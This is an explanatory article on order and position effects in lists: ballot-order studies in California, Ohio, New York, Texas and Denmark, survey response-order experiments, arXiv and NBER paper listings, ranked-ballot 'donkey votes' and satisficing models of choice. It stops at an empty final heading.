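# Order and position effects in ballots, search rankings and menus of options

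## What a position effect is and how it is measured

People often choose from lists, such as ballots, search results and menus. A position effect is the change in how often they choose an option when only its place in the list changes. Research on ballots goes back to the 1950s, and survey researchers, psychologists and economists have since looked for the effect in many other settings. The effect is now also relevant to AI models, which pick from lists and order lists for people.

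One of the clearest cases is the email of new paper titles that the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American organisation that circulates new economics papers, sends to more than 23,000 subscribers every Monday. In 2013 and 2014 the email listed about twenty papers on average, in an order that depended on when staff finished their paperwork. Feenberg, Ganguli and colleagues (2017), in *It's Good to Be First*, compared papers from the same week and found that first place brought a paper 33% more views, 29% more downloads and 27% more citations, even though each email went out only once and citations build up over years.

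### The definition

Take one option in a list with K places, and let p(k) stand for the probability that a person chooses it when it stands in place k. Everything else stays fixed: the rival options, the wording, the kind of people choosing. The position effect of place k is

E(k) = p(k) − [p(1) + p(2) + … + p(K)] / K

The position effect at place k is an option's probability of being chosen there minus its average probability of being chosen over all places. Suppose a restaurant prints four versions of its menu, moving the soup down one line each time.

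| Place of the soup | Diners who order it | Position effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | +4 percentage points |
| 2 | 20% | −2 percentage points |
| 3 | 19% | −3 percentage points |
| 4 | 23% | +1 percentage point |

The average is 22%, and by this definition the effects must add up to zero. Differences between percentages are measured in percentage points, so a rise from 22% to 26% is four points, or a relative rise of about 18%. The NBER figures are relative rises, which always look larger than points when the starting share is small.

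Researchers can report different numbers for the same behaviour because they do not all compare the same places. Some compare the first place with the average of the rest, which gives 5.3 points for the soup, and others compare the first with the last, which gives three. With only two options, the difference between the places is exactly twice the effect as defined here.

Holding everything else fixed is slightly tricky, because moving the soup also moves other dishes up or down. The usual solution is to average over the orders of the other dishes. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026), a paper on AI models that select one answer from several, sets a stricter standard, defining a decision rule as order-invariant if every possible order of the options yields the same probabilities. An order-invariant chooser shows no position effect, but a chooser with no position effect can still be sensitive to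 order. For example, the soup might sell equally well on average in all four places and still sell better whenever it comes straight after the tripe.

### Why raw counts mislead

Counting how often people pick the first option is the simplest way to look for a position effect, but it is nearly useless by itself because options are usually put first for a reason. According to an MIT Election Lab explainer updated in October 2026, some American states list incumbents at the top of the ballot, and others start with the party that won the last vote for governor. Such candidates would do well anywhere on the ballot. Merit and position are therefore confounded, meaning that they vary together and their effects can't be separated by counting alone.

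In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) paid people to answer questions from several existing collections. One of these, GPQA Diamond, is a set of very hard science questions whose data file always lists the correct answer first. The researchers' interface kept that order, so option 1 was always correct. Participants picked option 1 in 38.2% of responses to these questions, compared with 20.9% on other multiple-choice sets, where the answers were in random order.

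The 17-point gap cannot be attributed to position alone, because option 1 was also the right answer and participants could search the web for it. A group with no preference for any position would have produced the same figure by answering 38.2% of the questions correctly. The 20.9% figure is also an unreliable baseline, because the study's multiple-choice questions had between two and eleven options, and a blind guess picks option 1 half the time with two options but 9% of the time with eleven. Some of the gap may be a position effect, but these data cannot show how much. If the interface had shuffled the four answers, the right one would have come first about a quarter of the time, and any excess of first choices over 25% would have suggested a position effect.

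Confounding also arises when people can compete to have their own option listed first. arXiv, the online repository where physicists post new papers, announces each weekday's submissions in rough order of receipt. Its deadline at the time of the research was 16:00 US eastern time, so a paper that arrived just afterwards would appear at or near the top of the next day's list. Astrophysicists noticed this, and submissions spiked in the ten minutes after the deadline. Papers at the top went on to collect more citations, which may have been because more people saw them or because authors timed their best work to be listed first.

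Dietrich (2008) used submission times to separate papers that authors had pushed to the top from papers that had landed there by chance, and concluded that both self-promotion and position explained the higher citation counts. Haque and Ginsparg (2009) found that astrophysics papers listed first had a median citation count 83% higher than papers lower down, but that the advantage was 44% for papers listed first by accident. The raw comparison had therefore overstated the effect of position by nearly a factor of two.

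The 44% figure comes from only 147 papers, too few for firm conclusions about first place alone. Haque and Ginsparg got a more solid result when they pooled the accidental papers in the top three places, which had a median of 12 citations, compared with 9 for papers in places 10 to 40.

### Letting chance set the order

The remedy is to assign the order each person sees at random, so that nobody who knows or cares about the options' merit chooses it. Strong and weak options are then equally likely to appear in every position, and people who like an option are equally likely to see it in any position. If the results differ between positions by more than chance can explain, position must be the cause.

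Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues (2007), in *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally*, drew on 548 experiments from Gallup telephone polls in which a random half of the respondents heard two answers in one order and the other half heard them reversed. The researchers subtracted the percentage who chose an answer when it came first from the percentage who chose it when it came last. Because this compares an answer with itself, its popularity cancels out.

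Reversing a longer list doesn't measure the effect of every position. Krosnick and Alwin (1987), in *An Evaluation of a Cognitive Theory of Response-Order Effects in Survey Measurement*, analysed a survey in which interviewers handed people a card listing thirteen qualities of a child and asked for the three most desirable. About two-thirds of the respondents saw the standard card, and the rest saw the same list in reverse order. "Has good manners" was first on the standard card, and 26.4% included it in their three. When it was last, on the reversed card, 10.1% did. The seventh quality was in the middle of both cards, and its share hardly differed, at 3.1% on the standard card and 2.7% on the reversed one. That is a useful check on the method, but because the middle quality never moved, the design couldn't measure the effect of the middle position. The assignment of cards was also flawed,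 since people with the standard card were better educated. Krosnick and Alwin judged that this had probably made the order effect look smaller than it was.

Rotation means printing a list in several versions so that each option appears in each place equally often. Three options need three versions: ABC, BCA and CAB. Rotation does not balance which options appear next to each other, since B still comes immediately after A in two of the three versions.

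Outside the laboratory, researchers look for a natural experiment, a real situation in which chance or a rule assigned the order. The NBER email is one, and its value depends on whether the order was as good as random. Feenberg and colleagues found no significant link between a paper's position and signs of its quality, such as a highly cited author. The employee who built the list told them that no author had ever asked her about placement. Position did vary with the day of submission and processing delays, so the researchers adjusted for both. In September 2015 the NBER removed the problem by randomising the order separately in each announcement.

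Randomizing ballot order only once can still give a misleading estimate of the position effect. California draws a random alphabet for each statewide election and then rotates the candidates through its 80 Assembly districts. In the 2000 presidential election, George W. Bush's vote share was more than nine points higher in districts that listed him first than in those that listed him last, and earlier researchers attributed this to a position effect. Ho and Imai (2008), in *Estimating Causal Effects of Ballot Order from a Randomized Natural Experiment*, found that the share of registered Republicans varied with Bush's ballot position in almost the same way. Voters had registered before the election, so ballot order could not have caused that pattern. With seven candidates, Bush was listed first in only eleven or twelve districts, and by chance those districts had relatively many registered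 Republicans.

Their first correction was to compare first place with all the other places together. This comparison uses every district, and it cut Bush's apparent gain to about one point, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Their second was to use many lotteries, covering 80 races with 473 candidates, so that chance geographic differences could cancel out.

### Which places gain

A primacy effect is an advantage for options near the start of a list, and a recency effect is an advantage for options near the end. Both can occur in the same list. The last paper in the NBER email also gained views and downloads, though fewer than the first, and showed no clear gain in citations. *Last but not Least* (2010), a follow-up to the work on the top places in arXiv's daily announcement, found that papers near the end also drew more readers and citations.

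A measured position effect always refers to some numbering of the places, which may differ from the order in which people read. Roughly 75% of the mathematicians and 85% of the computer scientists who used arXiv's web pages read the daily list in reverse order, so they saw the last paper on the official list first. The share varied widely between fields. An effect found at the end of a list may therefore depend partly on which end people read first.

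Position effects also depend on whether people see the options all at once or receive them one at a time. Krosnick and Alwin expected primacy when respondents hold a card, because the early items get the most thought. They expected recency when an interviewer reads the answers aloud, because each new answer interrupts thinking about the previous one, and only the last is followed by a pause. Both predictions have support. The card with the thirteen qualities produced primacy. In the telephone polls, Holbrook and colleagues found an average advantage of 2.19 points for the answer read last. Recency was significant in 19.2% of the experiments and primacy in 1.8%, while most showed no significant effect.

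The boundary between lists seen all at once and lists seen in sequence is not always sharp. The psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel had expected diners to favour the middle of a menu, as people do when they take one of several identical cans from a shelf. A student of hers found the opposite, a small but persistent advantage for the first and last dishes. Bar-Hillel (2019) later argued in *Why Didn't I See It Earlier?* that although a whole menu is visible at once, people have to read it line by line, unlike a row of identical cans, so they process it as a sequence.

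The most favored position varies by setting. *Position Effects in Choice from Simultaneous Displays* (Bar-Hillel, 2015) reports that the first position does best on ballots and the middle does best in multiple-choice tests. The result for tests is disputed, since the MIT Election Lab refers to older research in which students guessed from among the first few answers.

### Defaults, omissions and wording

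Three other features of a list can change choices and are easily mistaken for the effect of its order. One is the default, the option that applies if a person does nothing. Web forms often tick the first option in advance, so a high share for that option could be due to the tick, its position or both. To separate the two effects, a designer has to move the tick without changing the order, or change the order while keeping the tick on the same option.

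Researchers measure a position effect by comparing lists that have the same contents in different orders, whereas leaving an option out changes what people can choose. A very low place can still come close to omission. For example, a standard browser window showed only the first two of about thirty papers on arXiv's astrophysics list. Researchers call looking at an item "examination", which is separate from choosing the item after looking.

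Wording is a third factor. In the 2026 race for the US Senate in Alaska, the Republican incumbent, Dan Sullivan, faced a challenger named Daniel J. Sullivan Jr. Alaska rotates the order of its candidates, so neither man could be listed first on every ballot. After a court case, election officials printed the incumbent as "Sullivan, Dan S. (Registered Republican) Incumbent" and the challenger with his name alone. Rotation doesn't even out this difference, because each candidate keeps the same label wherever he is listed.

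### Shares and winners

A position effect can change shares without changing who or what wins. On the card of thirteen qualities, "is honest" fell from 65.7% to 48.4% when it moved from third place to eleventh, but it was still the most popular choice. "Has good manners" lost about as many points and dropped from fifth in popularity to eleventh. Whether the winner changes depends on the distance to the nearest rival. A shift of two points from the leading candidate to the other would reverse a 51% to 49% result, but not a 60% to 40% one.

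Election studies therefore report effects on either the chance of winning or the number of votes, and the two are easy to confuse. Marc Meredith and Yuval Salant, whose work on California city councils and school boards the MIT Election Lab summarises, found that candidates listed first won office four to five percentage points more often than otherwise expected. This figure does not directly measure how many votes moved. Ho and Imai estimated the votes gained from being listed first and compared that gain with the winner's margin. In 7 of 59 primary races, the runner-up's gain was statistically significant and possibly larger than the margin. In general elections, they found no conclusive effect on the major candidates.

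## The advantage of being listed first on a ballot

By the late 1990s political scientists had published about two dozen studies of ballot order, but few could separate order from other causes. Most dealt with alphabetical ballots, on which a candidate called Adams might gain votes because her name came first or because voters liked the name. Voters might favor such names because people tend to like their own initials, and more surnames begin with letters from the first half of the alphabet. In the 1996–97 telephone book for Columbus, Ohio, those surnames took up 655 pages, against 374 for the rest. Miller and Krosnick (1998), in *The Impact of Candidate Name Order on Election Outcomes*, reviewed 24 earlier studies and found only two without a serious flaw in design or analysis, neither of which had detected any effect.

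### Ohio in 1992 and New York in 1998

Ohio allowed a better test because its election officials rotate the order of names between precincts, the smallest areas for which they count votes. Miller and Krosnick analysed 118 races from the 1992 general election in the counties around Columbus, Cleveland and Cincinnati, which had more than 4,300 precincts in total. They found reliable order effects in 48% of the races. In those races, being listed first nearly always helped, by an average of 2.5 percentage points, and in some races moving from last to first added as much as six points, according to Ohio State University, where both researchers worked. Some of the other races may have had effects that went undetected, because they covered a single district with relatively few precincts, where only a large effect could be distinguished from chance.

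Miller and Krosnick thought that effects of this size had "probably done little to undermine the democratic process". Koppell and Steen (2004), in *The Effects of Ballot Position on Election Outcomes*, called this conclusion premature because the Ohio data included no primaries, the elections in which a party's voters choose its candidate. Party labels don't help voters choose in a primary because all the candidates have the same one. Where one party dominates, its primary may also be the only competitive election.

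The 1998 Democratic primary in New York City had 79 contests and rotated the names across 5,616 precincts. Researchers counted the votes for each position on the ballot, regardless of whose name was there. With four candidates, each name appears in each position in about a quarter of the precincts, so each position should get about 25% of the vote if order makes no difference. In the primary for governor, the four positions got 27.3%, 24.0%, 23.5% and 25.3%. The first position therefore had an advantage of 2.3 points over an even share, and the last did better than either of the middle ones. In the other three statewide primaries, the first position's advantage was between 1.6 and 2.2 points.

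The effects were larger in the 75 local contests, with a median of 3.6 points, but also much noisier, ranging from a loss of 10.6 points to a gain of 11.4. Only 17 of the gains were statistically significant. The consistency of the pattern is more persuasive than any single contest. Candidates did better when listed first than in any other position in 71 of the 79 contests. Chance alone would have produced about 40 if every contest had two candidates, and fewer with more candidates. In seven contests the advantage was larger than the winner's margin, so a ballot with one fixed order could have changed the result. Koppell and Steen compared a fixed-order ballot to a state programme that gives a cash grant to one candidate in each contest, chosen by lottery.

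### The California alphabet lottery

California has used a lottery to order names on the ballot since 1975, when its Supreme Court rejected both alphabetical order and the rule that put incumbents first. State officials seal each letter of the alphabet in an opaque capsule, shake the capsules in a container and draw all 26. The resulting alphabet sets the order of names in the first Assembly district, where the rotation begins. Ho and Imai checked 23 of these alphabets and found no sign that anyone had tampered with the draw.

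The table gives some of their estimates for statewide races from 1978 to 2002. Each figure is the percentage-point difference in vote share between being listed first and being listed anywhere else. For party primaries, the share is of that party's vote. The figures in brackets are standard errors, and the true value usually lies within two standard errors of the estimate.

| Candidates | General elections | Primaries |
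|---|---|---|
| Republican | −0.06 (0.53) | 2.16 (0.46) |
| Democratic | 0.05 (0.46) | 1.89 (0.32) |
| Libertarian | 0.23 (0.02) | 6.59 (1.42) |
| Green | 0.56 (0.17) | 3.15 (1.16) |
| Nonpartisan | 1.95 (0.30) | 3.44 (0.78) |

In general elections, Ho and Imai detected no gain for the two major parties from being listed first. Their standard errors rule out large effects, but not a gain or loss of up to about one percentage point. Minor parties gained fractions of a point, which can be a lot for a party with very few votes. John Hagelin, for example, received about 0.1% of California's vote in the 2000 presidential election, and being listed first gained him 0.06 points.

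In primaries, everyone gained from being listed first, including the leading candidates of the major parties. Some of the estimated gains were much larger than the average. In the 1998 Republican primary for lieutenant governor, which Tim Leslie won by ten points, being listed first added an estimated 11 points to Leslie's vote and nine to that of the runner-up, Richard Mountjoy. Leslie's estimate has a standard error of 6.8 and could easily be due to chance, but Mountjoy's is unlikely to be, since its standard error is 2.2.

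### The dispute over prominent races

Some researchers dispute that ballot order has no effect on major-party candidates in general elections. In 2003 Krosnick, Miller and Michael Tichy argued that ballot order caused the 9.5-point difference, described earlier, between George W. Bush's results in first and last place in California. Ho and Imai objected that registered Republicans were unevenly spread across the districts, and they raised two further objections that would hold even if the districts had been evenly matched.

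One problem was multiple testing. Krosnick's team ran a separate test for each of seven candidates and counted a result as significant if chance would produce it less than 10% of the time. If order had no effect and the tests were independent, the probability of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.9⁷, or 52%. After a standard correction for this, the Bush result was no longer significant.

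The other objection was to the statistical model, which assumed that a candidate loses the same number of votes with each step down the ballot. Under this model, Al Gore, the Democratic candidate, was estimated to gain 2.2 points by moving from last place to first. In a direct comparison of the two places, he lost 4.5 points. Because the sign of the estimate depends on the method, it is a poor basis for any conclusion about Gore, or about Bush in the same race.

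In Ohio State University's *New research shows candidate name order will matter in California recall election*, Krosnick suggested that order might matter in the 2003 election because some voters who find several candidates equally appealing default to the first. Voters were deciding whether to remove California's governor and who should replace him, with a very long list of candidates. Ho and Imai later found that name order had no detectable effect on the major candidates in that election.

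*Prevalence and Moderators of the Candidate Name-Order Effect* analysed 402 candidates in 76 statewide general elections in California and found a small effect whichever method the researchers used. This counters the sceptics' claim that the effect was merely a product of bad statistics. A small effect is also compatible with Ho and Imai's estimates for the major parties, given their margin of error, so the two sides disagree less than the 9.5-point figure suggests.

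Other evidence is mixed. The MIT Election Lab describes a study of California's 1998 general election by Michael Alvarez, Betsy Sinclair and Richard Hasen, in which some candidates lost votes when listed first, and being listed last gained votes as often as being listed first. It also cites the economist Darren Grant, who studied nearly five decades of Wyoming elections and found that laws giving the top ballot position to the party that won a previous election added two points or more to the vote for that party's candidates. This effect, on major parties in general elections, is too large to be consistent with Ho and Imai's figures. But such laws put the already stronger party first, so the estimate depends on how well the analysis separates the effect of position from that strength.

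The dispute matters most when an election is very close. Florida lists the governor's party first on every ballot, and in 2000 the governor was Bush's brother. Krosnick told Ohio State University that being listed first "almost certainly" won Bush the state. The official margin was 537 votes out of about six million, so an advantage of a hundredth of a point would have been enough. No study of ballot order can measure an effect that small. Krosnick's conclusion follows if being listed first gave Bush an advantage of ordinary size, but the California results leave it uncertain whether presidential candidates get one.

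He made a similar claim about Donald Trump's victory in 2016. The statistician Andrew Gelman replied in *A Bayesian take on ballot order effects* that ballot order would have had to cause a 1.2% swing in Florida, which was more than he thought likely. But Gelman believed the election would have been much closer without ballot order effects, and he accepted them as one of several causes that together decided the result.

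### Low-profile races in Texas

Grant's estimates from Texas are the largest in the American research described here. Texas draws the order of names separately in each county for primaries and their runoffs. This is a stronger design than California's single draw, because chance matches between ballot order and local politics tend to cancel out across counties. Grant used all 24 statewide contests in the 2014 Democratic and Republican primaries and runoffs. Moving from last place to first had little effect in a few well-publicised races, but it raised a candidate's vote share by nearly ten percentage points in judicial and other low-profile contests.

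Grant's result differs from those of other studies partly because the studies made different comparisons. Grant compared first place with last, while Ho and Imai compared first place with the average of all the others, which would give a smaller number if a candidate's share falls steadily down the list. This does not explain the whole gap between two points and ten. Individual primaries in New York and California did show gains of around ten points, but these were exceptions.

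Gelman thought it made sense that ballot order would matter more in minor races. He saw no use in testing whether the effect exists, since nobody doubts that it is above zero somewhere. The open question was its size, and he said he did not know whether ten points was plausible. The paper had no scatterplots to let readers judge the raw data. Its statistical model was complicated and left out the candidate with the fewest votes in each race, for reasons he could not work out.

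### From votes to victories

Researchers had usually judged how often first place changes who wins by counting the races in which the estimated gain from being listed first was larger than the winner's margin. This count can be misleading because the winner may not have been listed first. In Australia, Amy King and Andrew Leigh found that the estimated advantage exceeded the margin in 40 of 595 House of Representatives races, but the winner had been listed first in only five of those 40.

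Meredith and Salant (2012), in *On the Causes and Consequences of Ballot Order Effects*, counted winners directly in 7,846 races for California city councils and school boards held between 1995 and 2008. These races list candidates by an alphabet drawn by lottery, without rotation. All voters in a race see the same order, so different orders can't be compared within one race, but across thousands of races the lottery should put equally strong candidates in every position. Incumbents made up 35.0% of the candidates listed first, close to the 34.2% that a fair draw would give.

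In 523 of the races, five candidates competed for two seats. If order had no effect, candidates in each ballot position would be expected to win about 209 times, or two-fifths of the 523 races. From top to bottom, the five positions had 247, 213, 200, 174 and 212 winners. Over all 7,846 races, first-listed candidates won 55.1% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected without an order effect. The expected rate is high because many races filled two or three seats.

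Meredith and Salant calculated that the candidate listed first wins about one in ten of the elections that he or she would otherwise lose.

- Without an order effect, first-listed candidates would lose 100 − 50.3 = 49.7 races in every 100.
- They won 55.1 − 50.3 = 4.8 more races than expected.
- The share of expected defeats that became victories is 4.8 / 49.7, or 9.7%.

Candidates listed first win extra victories in about one of every 21 races, so it would be wrong to conclude that ballot order decides one election in ten.

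Most of the loss fell on candidates in the middle of the ballot, who won 2.5 percentage points less often than expected. Winners who had been listed first were also more likely than other winners to lose the next election, as one would expect if luck had helped some of them into office. This suggests that voters had ended up with weaker representatives.

In *Alphabet Soup*, Freeder, de Benedictis-Kessner and Bernhard (2025) extended the same archive of California results to 2021 and to more kinds of office, for a total of 29,076 elections. Because the two sets of races overlap, their study is not an independent confirmation. First-listed candidates received 33% of the vote on average and the rest 22.9%, but this ten-point gap overstates the advantage of being listed first, even though the order was random. A two-person race adds one candidate to each group, while a ten-person race adds one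 to the first group and nine to the second, so the second group's average is weighted more heavily toward crowded races, where candidates tend to receive smaller shares. After adjusting for the number of candidates, Freeder and colleagues estimated that being listed first added 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points to a candidate's vote share and 4.7 to 5.8 points to the chance of winning.

Meredith and Salant estimated a larger gain in votes, 2.3 points, but they multiplied each candidate's share by the number of seats, so each of their points is a smaller share of all the votes cast. Their average also excludes two-candidate races.

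The new finding in *Alphabet Soup* is that being listed first helps non-white candidates more than white ones. Among non-incumbents, non-white candidates gained 1.9 points from first place and white candidates gained 1.2, a difference that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.008). Women and men gained about equally. The racial gap was widest in the most Republican quarter of the data, where non-white candidates gained about three points and white candidates about one, and it almost vanished in the most Democratic counties. Freeder and colleagues suggest that voters are more likely to overlook non-white candidates, who on average raise less money, so the extra attention from being listed first helps them more. In Republican counties, first place may also offset a stereotype that non-white candidates are liberal.

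The overall racial difference is better supported than the reasons for it. Freeder and colleagues used software to infer race from names and measured voters' politics by county, so they could not see which voters responded to the order. They found the racial gap mainly in counties with large Hispanic populations, where the explanation could also be that Hispanic voters notice and support a candidate from their own group. They also made many comparisons, dividing the candidates by race, gender, election date and type of county, so some of the smaller differences may be the kind of false positives Ho and Imai warned about.

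### What enlarges or shrinks the effect

Most researchers expect order to matter more when voters know less, and the evidence on publicity broadly supports this. In Ohio, Miller and Krosnick found stronger effects in races with little press coverage and in counties where voters knew less about politics. Freeder and colleagues found the largest effects for offices such as treasurer, clerk and school board member, and a smaller, statistically insignificant one for mayors. *Moderators of Candidate Name-Order Effects in Elections* describes an experiment showing that information itself can affect the size of the advantage. People in an internet survey read about two invented candidates and voted for one. The first name had the usual advantage, which was strongest among people who had received less information. However, Ho and Imai found no clear link between the size of the effect and the prominence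 of the office in general elections, and in primaries the effects were sometimes larger for major offices.

Party labels seem to protect major candidates from order effects in general elections, and Ohio's races without labels showed larger effects than those with them. But the influence of labels is hard to isolate because races without them are usually also obscure. The only nonpartisan office in Ho and Imai's data was the state superintendent of education, so they could not separate the effect of the missing label from that of the office's low profile. Ohio's city council elections allow a better comparison because some have labels and some do not. In earlier work on those elections, Meredith and Salant found a similar advantage to being listed first with and without labels.

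The advantage of being listed first is larger in races with more candidates. In Meredith and Salant's data, it was about 1.5 percentage points of vote share in races with three or four candidates and 3.4 points in races with five to nine. The number of candidates is not randomly assigned, however, and they caution that crowded races may differ in other ways.

The results on incumbency look contradictory, partly because researchers have tested two different questions. The first is whether order matters less when an incumbent is running, since voters then have an easy way to choose. Miller and Krosnick found that it did, as did Ho and Imai in primaries, but Meredith and Salant found no significant difference. The second is whether incumbents themselves gain less than other candidates from being listed first. In the races Meredith and Salant studied, being first raised incumbents' chance of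 winning by two points more than it raised other candidates'. Strong candidates in general seemed to benefit most, at least in crowded races, which suggests that being listed first does more than attract the votes of people who pick a name blindly.

Findings on election timing are the least consistent. Ho and Imai predicted smaller effects in presidential years, but in Senate races, the only ones they could compare, the effects were generally larger. Freeder and colleagues expected larger effects when local races share a ballot with national ones, because such elections bring in voters who know little about local candidates. They estimated effects of 1.5 points in presidential years and 1.1 points when local elections were held separately, a difference that could be due to chance. Meredith and Salant found no reliable difference either.

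### Evidence from other countries

Researchers have reported advantages for candidates listed early on ballots in Australia, Britain, Colombia, South Korea and Spain, although many of the older studies used alphabetical ballots and have the problem described at the start of this section. King and Leigh estimated that being listed first in Australian House of Representatives elections adds about one percentage point to a candidate's vote share. Parties contest these elections, so this is further evidence that party labels do not always remove the effect.

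In many countries voters choose a party's list and may also pick one person on it. The parties usually decide the order and put their best candidates at the top, which makes the effect of first place almost impossible to separate from the candidates' quality. *Ballot Position and Election Results* (Blom-Hansen, Elklit and colleagues, 2014) avoids this problem by using Danish ballots. Local election boards in Denmark may split a long ballot into columns to save space, but only after the parties have submitted their lists. A candidate listed ninth, for example, may land at the top of the second column by accident.

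Blom-Hansen and colleagues examined 10,207 candidates in the 2013 Danish local and regional elections. Gender and having a non-Danish name predicted which candidates filled the first three places on a party's list, as would be expected if parties chose them deliberately. These traits did not predict who appeared at the top of later columns. Candidates at the top of the second column gained 3.7 percentage points of the personal votes cast for their party's candidates. The average candidate received 11%, so this was a relative gain of about a third. The effect was larger in regional elections, where voters know the candidates less well.

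The benefit of being at the top of the second column was consistent across the statistical models, but the estimates for the fourth and fifth columns, which few ballots had, were sometimes negative. The Danish result also helps explain why party labels might not prevent an order effect. A label helps voters choose between parties, but it doesn't help them choose among candidates of the same party, whether on a party's list or in an American primary.

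### Ranked ballots

In some elections, voters rank the candidates instead of choosing one. The ballot is often a grid with a row for each candidate and a column for each rank. The order of the candidates can influence a voter in two ways. A candidate may get a better rank because of the row they are listed in, which is an ordinary position effect. Voters may also fill in the ovals to make a shape, whoever the candidates are, which Atsusaka (2024) calls pattern ranking in *Analyzing Ballot Order Effects When Voters Rank Candidates*.

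The best-known pattern is the straight diagonal, which Australians call a donkey vote, where the voter ranks the candidates 1, 2, 3, 4 from top to bottom. It gives the first-listed candidate a first choice, so it looks just like a position effect in a count of first choices. A voter who fills in 4, 3, 2, 1 or a zigzag is ignoring the candidates just as thoroughly, but that count would not reveal it.

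Randomising the order of the names makes it possible to detect the patterns. If a voter sincerely ranks four candidates A, B, C, D and their names appear in random order, her numbers are equally likely to form any of the 24 possible sequences down the page. The same holds for every other sincere voter, so each sequence should appear on 1/24 of the ballots, or 4.2%, however popular A is. If some sequences appear much more often, some voters must be following a pattern.

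Atsusaka looked for position effects in surveys before the November 2022 elections, asking 258 people in Oakland to rank the candidates for mayor and 354 people in Alaska to rank those for the US House and Senate. The surveys showed little sign of such effects. Of 264 estimates, one for each candidate in each position on each of two measures, 91% were statistically insignificant, and the remaining 24 showed almost no consistent direction. Chance alone would have made about 13 significant. But with samples this small, the surveys could easily have missed effects of two or three points like those in American primaries.

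Pattern ranking was much easier to see. In the Alaska surveys, the diagonal came up far more often than 4.2% of the time. Atsusaka also asked each person to rank the same candidates twice, with the names in a new random order. People with stable preferences would have had to change their numbers when the names moved. But 31% of respondents in the House question and 37% in the Senate question gave the same sequence of numbers both times, although only 3% and 1.6% had seen the names in the same order.

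Real ballots gave a lower figure. Alaska lists candidates alphabetically in its first state House district and rotates the names through the other 39. For each of the four printed orders in the 2022 Senate race, Atsusaka compared the share of voters who ranked the candidates in exactly that order in districts that used it and districts that did not. The differences were between 0.6 and 3.2 percentage points, which suggests that about 0.6% to 3% of the ballots were donkey votes. The calculation covers only people who ranked all four candidates, and it assumes that voters in districts with different ballots had similar preferences. Each order appeared in only ten districts, so a chance match between ballot order and local politics could distort the estimate, as happened with Bush in California.

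Rotation and randomisation give every candidate the same chance of benefiting from a diagonal, but they leave the patterned votes in the count. Atsusaka therefore warns that pattern ranking may affect a result even when the order of the names is random.

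## Why people take the first acceptable option

Election results can show that being listed first helps a candidate without showing why. Researchers most often attribute this advantage to satisficing, which means going down a list and taking the first option that is good enough. The social scientist Herbert Simon developed the idea in the 1950s because he doubted that people could compare every option and choose the best, as economists usually assumed they did.

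### Good enough, or not worth looking further

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, Simon gave the example of someone selling a house. Offers come in one at a time, and the seller has to accept or refuse each before seeing the next. If she regards $15,000 as acceptable, she takes the first offer of at least that much, even though a later buyer might have paid $25,000. Her standard can change with experience. In his 1978 Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon explained that people tend to expect more when good options are plentiful and less when they are scarce.

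Satisficing causes a position effect only if people examine the options in list order. A chess player who finds a forced checkmate usually plays it without looking for another, but Simon had no theory to predict which checkmate the player would find first. A ballot is easier to analyse because most voters presumably start at the top.

Economists have another explanation for why people stop early, the costly-search model, in which a person keeps looking as long as the expected gain from seeing one more option is greater than the effort. For example, suppose the seller of the house must sell by Wednesday, and each day brings one offer, equally likely to be $12,000, $15,000 or $18,000.

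- On Wednesday she has to take whatever comes, which will be $15,000 on average.
- On Tuesday she should therefore refuse $12,000. By doing so she can expect $18,000, $15,000 or (by waiting) $15,000, an average of $16,000.
- On Monday she should refuse anything below $16,000, so only an offer of $18,000 will do.

The lowest offer a seller should accept on any day is the price she can expect if she waits, and any cost of waiting would lower it. To calculate it, she needs the probabilities of all future offers, which Simon thought people rarely know. The seller in his model starts with a high price and adjusts it after seeing what buyers offer. He accepted that in the long run this might lead to the same choices as the full calculation.

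In Ho and Imai's costly-search model of voting, voters read the names in printed order, and thinking about each candidate takes mental effort. They stop when the expected benefit of considering the next candidate is smaller than the effort. That benefit is tiny because a single vote almost never decides an election. The model predicts larger order effects for obscure offices, crowded races and ballots without party labels, which fits much of the evidence from American elections. It predicts no advantage for the last name, but the last candidate in New York's 1998 primary for governor did better than the two in the middle.

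Choices alone cannot show whether someone is satisficing. If researchers don't know the order in which a person looked at the options, they can explain any choice by assuming the chosen option came first and was good enough. *Testing the Satisficing Model Using Web Browsing Data* (Dean, 2017) describes two patterns to look for when the order is known. A satisficer should choose the last option she looked at, unless she has looked at all of them, and she should be less likely to keep searching after seeing a good one.

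In *Search and Satisficing*, Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011) had people choose between amounts of money, each written as a string of additions and subtractions. Most participants worked through the options one by one and stopped at a satisfactory amount. They settled for less when the sums were longer, as optimal search theory predicts, but held out for more when there were more options, which the standard version of that theory does not predict. Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues (2011) tracked people's eyes while they chose under time pressure, and concluded that the rule for stopping combined features of satisficing and optimal search.

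### A theory of choice from lists

The standard economic theory of choice deals with sets of options, which have no order. Rubinstein and Salant (2006), in *A model of choice from lists*, replaced the sets with lists. They describe a person by a rule D that picks one option from every possible list, and they ask what happens if someone cuts a list in two. A rule has the property they call partition independence if, for any list L₁ followed by any list L₂,

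D(L₁, L₂) = D(D(L₁), D(L₂))

In words, choosing from each part and then between the two winners gives the same result as choosing from the whole list.

Suppose an employer reads three applications, which deserve grades of 2, 1 and 3, in that order. If she satisfices and a 2 is good enough, she hires the first applicant. If she instead splits the list after the first name, picks a winner from each part and then chooses between the winners, she still hires the 2, because it comes before the 3. Another employer stops reading as soon as the quality drops and picks the best applicant she has read. She also hires the 2 from the full list, but she hires the 3 if the list is split, so her choice depends on how the list is divided.

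Rubinstein and Salant proved that under every rule with this property, the person ranks the options, possibly with ties, and takes the best. Order matters only when several options tie for best, and she then takes either the first or the last of them. A satisficer has just two ranks, acceptable and unacceptable, so many of her options tie. Someone who makes finer distinctions has fewer ties, so order affects her choices less.

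In later work, Salant modelled a decision-maker as a simple machine and measured a rule's complexity by the number of internal states the machine needs to follow it. He proved that any rule simpler than full maximisation is sensitive to how the options are presented. The rules that best balance simplicity and good choices are forms of satisficing in which the standard depends on what the person has already seen. These rules produce both primacy and recency effects, so an advantage for the name listed last is evidence against a fixed standard but not against satisficing in general.

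### An example with five candidates

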